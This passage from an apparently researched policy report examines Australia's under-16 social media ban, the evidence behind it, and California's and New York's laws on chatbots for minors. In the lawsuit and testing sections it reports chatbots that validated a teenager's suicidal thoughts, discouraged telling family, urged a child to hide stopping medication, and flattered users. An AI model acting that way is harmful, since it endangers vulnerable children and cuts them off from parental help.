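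In principle, this tests the effect on a whole population, which trials of individuals can't do. If teenagers use social media mainly because their friends do, removing them all at once should make it easier for each of them to stop.

By the regulator's count, platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the law's early months (Social Media Today). The study protocol *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* estimated that the law would affect about 1.2 million young people, which works out to about four accounts each. The total doesn't show how many of them stopped using social media, because a child could have lost several accounts and kept one, or opened another.

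For its evaluation, the regulator surveyed 4,121 children and their parents just before the law began, then questioned some of them again in March and April 2026. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results for 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both times.

| | Before the law | Three months after |
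|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's use (among children who used social media) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account ownership because children can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in, or borrow someone else's account. Among those who still had an account, half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's location, probably because few children needed one.

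Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being didn't measurably change. But very few children had stopped using social media, so this doesn't show that it is harmless. About 13% had lost every account they had on restricted platforms, and most of those still used the platforms without one. Even if all 13% had gained 0.3 SD in well-being, a large effect, the average would have risen by only 0.04 SD. By a rough calculation, this survey could reliably detect a rise of about 0.12 SD or more.

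The law may have changed what children think is normal before it changed what they do. Fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out (36%, down from 43%), and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. These changes matter if peer pressure is the main reason children join. But they could also come from the publicity around the law, and they may fade if children notice that their classmates are still online.

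The rise in the share of parents who didn't know about their child's use of social media may be a harmful side effect of the age limit. Some children may be hiding it, and some parents may assume the law has worked. Either way, a child who runs into trouble online is less likely to get help at home. The survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, so there is no sign yet that the age limit has pushed them towards AI companions. Most of them could still use social media, so they had little reason to switch.

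Independent studies have had similar results. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 teenagers aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). That difference may be a small effect of the law, but with so few teenagers of each age, it could easily be due to chance.

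A smaller study in *JAMA Pediatrics* surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

Some ways round the checks were simple. One 15-year-old got back into Instagram by scanning her mother's ID, according to The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026). The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over their enforcement. In December 2026 it imposed the first fine, charging TikTok A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents from an investigation. Parliament has also passed a "digital duty of care", which doesn't depend on keeping children off a platform altogether. From November 2027, it will require online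 services to protect children from harmful content.

### What the evaluation can't separate

Australia introduced the limit everywhere on one day, so the evaluation has no comparison group of Australian under-16s still under the old rules. This makes it hard to separate the law's effects from those of anything else that changed over those months. Children did more homework after the limit began, for example, but the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second fell in term time. The children were also a few months older by the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the fall in accounts probably understates the law's effect.

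Researchers could study the Australian law by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups would be similar in most ways, but they share classrooms, so this comparison would miss effects on whole peer groups, which the law offers a good opportunity to study. Comparing Australia with a similar country would capture those effects, but the two countries would differ in many ways besides the law.

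The regulator planned to run further surveys six, twelve and twenty-four months after the start, and to collect data directly from smartphones. If platforms begin checking ages properly between two of these surveys, comparing the results could be more informative than anything from the first year.

Xinhua lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among the countries already moving towards similar laws. In a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba warns these governments that passing a restriction isn't the same as enforcing it.

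### Is research too slow to help?

Orben, who earlier asked how large the effect is, now asks why it takes so long to find out. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her suicide, while scientists were still debating whether such technologies do harm. The average effect can be tiny even if online content contributes to deaths like hers.

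J. Nathan Matias, of Cornell University, and Orben describe what *Harmful effects of digital tech*, from St John's College, Cambridge, calls a "failing cycle". A company releases a product to millions of people. Funders pay for research only once the public is alarmed, and collecting good data over time takes years. By then the product has changed, or people have moved to a new one, and researchers have to start again. Companies also hold much of the data that would speed up the research.

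Studies of AI already lag behind the products they examine. The Turkish school trial used GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025, by which time pupils had better models. A ten-year study of children who grow up with AI companions would describe products no longer in use, although it might still show how children respond to a machine that always agrees with them.

Orben and Matias propose letting the public report suspected harms and help investigate them, so that scientists learn sooner where to look. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes this as a warning system, and points out that people who are told to wait for more evidence can stop trusting scientists. Orben and Matias also want researchers and governments to agree on "minimum viable evidence", the least that would justify acting. That minimum could be lower for a company that refuses to share its data, which would remove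 its reason to withhold the data.

A lower standard of evidence leads to more mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 suspected harms are real. A quick test that catches 9 of them but also flags a fifth of the other 90 would flag 27 in all, 18 of them wrongly. That might be acceptable for a warning label or a demand for data, but it would be much harder to defend closing a service that isolated teenagers rely on. Public reports also reflect who complains and what is in the news, so they are better for choosing what to study than for deciding what to ban.

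Przybylski, Orben's co-author in 2019, has since co-written a paper with a different priority. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should identify and fix the recurring weaknesses of social media research before many new studies on children and AI repeat them. Quicker research is no use if it relies on teenagers' guesses about their screen time and can't show whether they were lonely before they became users or became lonely as a result. But companies can release several new models in the time it takes researchers to agree on a better questionnaire, so this approach doesn't solve the timing problem.

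Acting early can also make it harder to gather evidence. O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) point out in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* that researchers often find teenage participants through social media. If the age limit works, researchers will have to go through schools and parents, and may lose the young people who don't want a parent to know they are taking part.

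A government that acts without waiting for more evidence can still plan to test whether its rule works. Australia has only eight states and territories, too few for a precise comparison if the rule started at different times in different places. But a ministry that wanted to keep companion chatbots off school devices could start with half of its schools, chosen by lottery as in a trial of a tutoring tool, and compare friendships and loneliness across whole year groups with those in the other half.

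## California's and New York's rules on chatbots for minors

California and New York allow children to use chatbots but restrict what the chatbots can do, whereas Australia tried to keep children off social media. California passed its first law on companion chatbots in 2025 and a much stricter one, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. In October, New York banned a dozen chatbot features for anyone under 18.

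Legislators relied mainly on deaths, lawsuits and tests in which chatbots gave alarming replies, because the large trials have all involved adults. That evidence justifies rules against chatbots encouraging self-harm, but it gives much less support to daily time limits or a ban on flattery. Neither law requires anyone to collect data on whether those limits or bans help.

### California's first law

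The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how a company sells it, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong in *Adam's Law* (2026). Covering them makes sense because children have most of their personal conversations with AI in general-purpose assistants.

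Companies must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish how they do it. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexual content. But companies can avoid knowing which users are minors by not asking their ages.

*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also gives reason to doubt that reminders would do much. It quotes research suggesting that users often know a companion chatbot isn't a person and respond to it emotionally anyway.

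### Adam's Law

In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. He said the bill might amount to a total ban. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but the two halted it after child-safety groups criticised it. Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, builds on that measure.

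A company must now either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. From 2027, California will require phones and computers to collect the user's age at set-up and send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Where that signal is missing, as it may be in a web browser, companies will have to follow the attorney general's rules on checking age. Eichen and Leong report that the draft rules accept face scans that estimate age, identity documents and cryptographic checks, but not the user's own statement of their age. The signal can also be wrong, as when a twelve-year-old borrows her father's laptop and is identified as an adult.

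GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text. For child users, companies must by default:

- turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations
- turn off push notifications
- limit each session to one hour, and total use to two hours a day

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A 17-year-old using ChatGPT to revise for an exam could reach her time limit, and if no parent has linked an account, nobody can extend it.

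Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Because the last rule covers the chatbot's behaviour, a prosecutor wouldn't need to measure "emotional dependence", which existing questionnaires may confuse with practical need.

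Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risk that it will harm children. The listed harms include "severe" psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child". Because this harm must be severe, a company wouldn't have to check whether its chatbot made every child slightly lonelier, by the tenth of a standard deviation that Zhao and colleagues found in adults. And if a chatbot seriously harmed only a few unusually vulnerable children, the company could argue that a reasonable child would have been fine.

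Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors from 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July. Between those dates, California may have no rule requiring chatbots to suggest that children take breaks.

### New York's dozen features

New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October, is more direct. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text printed in June, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. Some resemble items on California's list, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep secrets, but others go much further. A chatbot may not use flattery, present anything as its personal opinion, ask unprompted questions about a child's emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child.

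Suppose a 13-year-old shows a chatbot a poem and asks what it thinks. "I like the second verse best" is framed as a personal opinion, and "You have a real gift" is probably flattery. If the chatbot introduces itself as her writing tutor, it may be claiming a professional relationship. A cautious company would have the chatbot comment on rhythm and imagery without expressing preferences or encouraging her. That might help her poetry, but the remarks it would avoid are very different from the harms that led to the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

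New York's rule on memory could backfire. A chatbot may not use personal or health information that a child gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a boy says on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks a question that would worry anyone who knew that, a literal reading of the rule would require the chatbot to ignore what he said on Monday. California's law exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's text has no such exception.

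| | California (Adam's Law) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027, with most duties from July | January 2027 |
| Users whose age is unknown | Get the children's version | Can't have the banned features |
| Flattery | Companies must try to prevent praise that is excessive for the context | Banned |
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on | No old personal or health information |
| Time limits | One hour a session, two hours a day | None |
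| Risk assessments and audits | Yes | No |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | The attorney general |
| Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 per child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional | Up to $25,000 per violation |

New York's bill defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but it bans the features for any user whose age the company hasn't checked. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement from New York employers, calls this contradictory and says the bill would cover educational tools. The bill exempts chatbots that only provide research or technical help and can't discuss anything else. A tutor that can only discuss maths might qualify, but ChatGPT would not.

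### What persuaded legislators

A small number of deaths influenced these rules most. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that the chatbot had initiated abusive and sexual interactions with him. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that he began by using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, mentioned Raine on the day it passed unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Hochul cited him when she signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from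 pretending to be human with kids*).

These accounts come from lawsuits, so they give one side's version. The Setzer case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

Researchers from Common Sense Media, working with psychiatrists from Stanford, then posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Sanford (2025), in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, reports that the researchers easily elicited inappropriate conversations about sex, self-harm, violence and drugs. When one tester said that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods, the chatbot replied that it sounded like an adventure. The researchers described their results to California legislators in 2025. As with PIRG's test of a talking teddy bear, these tests don't show how often real children get such replies, and the products have changed.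 Character.AI has since announced a ban on under-18s.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about similar conversations that parents had reported. One chatbot had told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents.

Little of the evidence was experimental. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a study by Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science* in March 2026. In the study, AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. This is the best experimental support so far for the argument that chatbots could stop teenagers from learning to resolve quarrels, but the study measured attitudes after one conversation and did not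 track participants' friendships.

Legislators and journalists also relied on weak figures for how many children were affected. The committee's staff put companion use at roughly half of teenagers. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) repeats the 72% figure from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, which is probably too high. The California Senate Judiciary Committee was more careful and called the full effects on children "unknown".

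### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, eight more sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) summarises the claims. Iowa says that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends.

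These lawsuits came too late to influence the votes in either state, although they may have made it easier for Hochul to sign. The eight lawsuits also aren't separate findings, because the states share the same lawyers and the complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The states are using consumer protection laws, which mainly concern whether a company misled its customers. Iowa can try to show that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safer than it was, without having to prove that the chatbot makes teenagers lonelier on average. The approach worked against Meta, which agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, while researchers still disagreed about the average effect of social media.

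OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. Both figures may be correct even if the states' claims are true. Adam Raine's parents, for example, say he also used ChatGPT for homework.

### A documented injury and an average effect

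A lawsuit over a child's death is about whether a chatbot contributed to that death, while an experiment with a thousand adults measures how much chatbots affect people in general. The result of one doesn't determine the result of the other.

Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users and leaves their average loneliness unchanged, but each year it encourages ten suicidal teenagers, or one user in 100,000, instead of sending them to a crisis line. A year-long study would need about 300,000 users, about 24 times as many as the French trial had, for a 95% chance of including even one such case. A trial that finds no effect on average therefore gives almost no evidence about this kind of harm.

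Counting deaths among chatbot users doesn't show whether chatbots cause suicide. If half of all teenagers use chatbots and chatbots have no effect on suicide, about half of the teenagers who die by suicide will still have used one. The Raine and Setzer cases are different because there is a record of the conversations. If a chatbot told a boy not to speak to his mother, the record can establish that without a comparison group, but it is still uncertain whether he would have lived if the chatbot hadn't said it.

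Medicine handles the same problem with two kinds of evidence. Trials measure a drug's common effects, and doctors' reports reveal rare injuries after it goes on sale. A regulator may add a warning or withdraw a drug because of a few dozen reports if the injury is serious and the reports fit a pattern.

The case for regulating chatbots is stronger for some rules than for others. A ban on encouraging suicide needs only evidence that chatbots sometimes do it, because no child loses anything valuable if they stop. A two-hour daily limit affects every child who wants to use a chatbot for longer, including for homework or because they have nobody else to talk to, so a government should have some evidence that long use is harmful in general. The MIT and OpenAI trial found a link between heavy use and loneliness, but participants chose how long to chat, so the link doesn't show that heavy use causes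 loneliness.

### Who should have to prove what

In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, written for the American Institute for Boys and Men, Gill accepts that the evidence on AI companions is weak and thinks this is a reason for caution. He wants to replace "ship and see" with "prove then scale". Before offering a companion to many young people, a company would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that the companion does no net harm to six aspects of emotional development, with particular attention to vulnerable boys.

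Showing that a chatbot is safe for minors is hard, because a study can only show that any harm is probably smaller than some limit, and someone would have to decide which limit is acceptable. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 3,100 young people to rule out a rise in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 8,700 to rule out a rise of 0.06. The trial would also have to give children an unproven product, and by the time it had followed them for a year, the company would have replaced the model. Large companies could afford such trials more easily than small ones.

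Gill doesn't support a complete ban for minors. He points out that it could take away the only listener some teenagers have, and that age is a crude guide to risk. The children most likely to benefit are often the most likely to be harmed. In a British survey he cites, a quarter of vulnerable children said they would rather talk to AI than a real person, compared with 12% of other children.

Ambrose (2026) opposes this approach in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. She warns against "moral panic" and argues that legislators are copying ideas that failed with social media, such as age checks, time limits and bans. By August, states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots, and she expects a patchwork of rules that will be hard to follow and protect children poorly. She prefers better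 parental controls, rules on how chatbots respond to suicidal children, more research, and a "child flag" that parents could switch on once for a whole device.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ambrose says that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for some kind of regulation. Her child flag resembles the age signal that California already plans. The main difference is that hers would be voluntary, while California's law requires companies to check age another way when there is no signal. A voluntary flag protects the children whose parents know about it, and they may not be the children most at risk.

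She is right that age checks burden adults. If a face scan wrongly classed 3% of ten million adults as children, 300,000 people would have to show another proof of age or accept the children's version. New York tries to limit the intrusion by requiring companies to delete the information afterwards and to offer a method that doesn't depend on government ID. Australia has found that weak checks aren't a good answer either.

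Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age checks to satisfy both California's law and Colorado's chatbot law. California's and New York's design rules will be harder to reconcile, because California will let parents turn on a chatbot's memory, while New York won't let parents permit any banned feature. A company that wants one version for the whole country will probably adopt the stricter rule each time, so New York's law may end up determining how chatbots talk to children in states such as Texas.

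TechNet, an industry group, complained to the Assembly committee that SB 243 had been in force for only a few months and that there was "no empirical record" of whether it worked. That was true, and because California has replaced the three-hour reminder after a single year, the reminder's effect will probably never be known. But companies could make the same objection to any new rule, and the legislature couldn't have learned much by waiting, because SB 243 doesn't require companies to start reporting until July 2027.

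It would be fair to set the burden of proof separately for each feature. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer chatbots made adults more attached without improving their emotional or social health over a month. If the same is true of teenagers, most would lose little without simulated affection, so it is reasonable to ask companies to show a benefit before offering it. It would be much less reasonable to require proof before a teenager can use an assistant to revise chemistry.

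### Free speech

Companies may challenge both laws under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally bars the government from restricting speech. Courts haven't settled whether the amendment protects chatbot output.

The Assembly committee's analysis argues that the First Amendment mostly doesn't protect chatbot output. It quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares AI to a toaster, which has no rights of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court found that the First Amendment generally protects social media companies' choices about what to display, even when algorithms carry them out. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the protection may weaken when an AI determines what to display rather than applying people's choices. In the Setzer case, the judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence and let the lawsuit continue. Because the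 case was settled, no higher court will review that decision.

Sunstein also warns that restricting an AI's speech can violate people's rights, including those of teenagers who want to read a chatbot's answers. The committee replies that the bill mostly targets things that could get an adult into legal trouble if they said them to a child. That is convincing for sexual messages and encouragement to self-harm, but not for flattery or opinions, which adults can legally offer children. New York's ban on both is therefore probably the easiest part of either law to challenge. An earlier draft of California's law banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, which one industry group called too vague to follow. The final law uses narrower wording, referring to praise that is disproportionate to the context.

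### Washington and Beijing

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. The commission can use these orders to collect internal data that researchers could not get by asking, but not to impose new rules on chatbots.

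In Congress, the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by early January. When New York's law was signed, the Associated Press described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and President Trump was warning states not to regulate it.

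China's internet regulator published draft rules for "human-like" AI services in December 2025. The draft went further than California's or New York's rules in requiring companies to monitor their users. Companies would have to look for signs of dependence and extreme emotion and step in, remind people to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over if someone mentioned suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. Services above a certain size would also have to submit safety assessments to the government. These duties could produce a lot of information about heavy users, but they would require constant emotional monitoring, and the draft doesn't guarantee that outside researchers would see the results.

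### Which rules will show whether they work?

SB 243 is the only one of these state laws that requires public reporting. From July 2027, each company must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times it referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the figures.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret. If one company reports ten times as many as another, it may have more users, more distressed users, or software that sends the crisis line's number in response to harmless phrases such as "dying of embarrassment". An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 243* would have required counts of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. The second count would have directly measured the failure that legislators feared, but the final law includes neither.

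Adam's Law will produce far more documentation. Companies must have an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that, though those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Auditors will check whether a company follows the rules and has tested its safeguards, but not whether children are better off. The audit reports are confidential, and the public will see only a short summary. Earlier drafts required a yearly public report by the attorney general and gave researchers access to anonymised data from the audits. The successive versions collected by CalMatters (2026) show that the public report was later removed. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) had warned that it would bring major costs every year.

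The most useful part may be the complaints system that California's attorney general must set up by January 2028. The public will be able to report incidents involving companion chatbots, much as doctors report side effects. New York's attorney general must also maintain a complaints website, but New York's law doesn't require companies to report anything. Lines for Life, a suicide prevention charity, says in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* that a requirement in Oregon's new law will let the state measure the real-world effect of its safeguards.

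Averages will mislead here as well. Suppose that 98 of every 100 teenagers use a chatbot for 10 minutes a day and the other two use it for three hours. The average is 13.4 minutes, which fits OpenAI's figure of under 15. If California's two-hour limit works perfectly, the average falls only to 12.2 minutes, even though the two heaviest users each use the chatbot for an hour less a day. A regulator would need to know how many children reach the limit, how many parents raise it, and whether children who reach it switch to another company's chatbot, since the limit applies to each company separately.

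Researchers could still use difference-in-differences to compare New York, whose rules start in January, with states that have none. They would need to survey New York teenagers before 1 January, because existing surveys include too few of them. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey covered 1,204 children, perhaps 70 of them in New York. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,600 teenagers there and as many in states without such a law. Even then, the difference might be due to something else that changed in New York at the same time.

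California could measure the effects of its time and memory limits better, because companies control the default settings on every account. The attorney general could ask the legislature to let large companies switch on the limits for a randomly chosen half of child accounts in July 2027 and for the rest three months later. The rules on self-harm and sexual content would apply to every child from the start. Surveys of both halves in September would show whether the limits had changed how children slept, how lonely they felt or how often they saw their friends.
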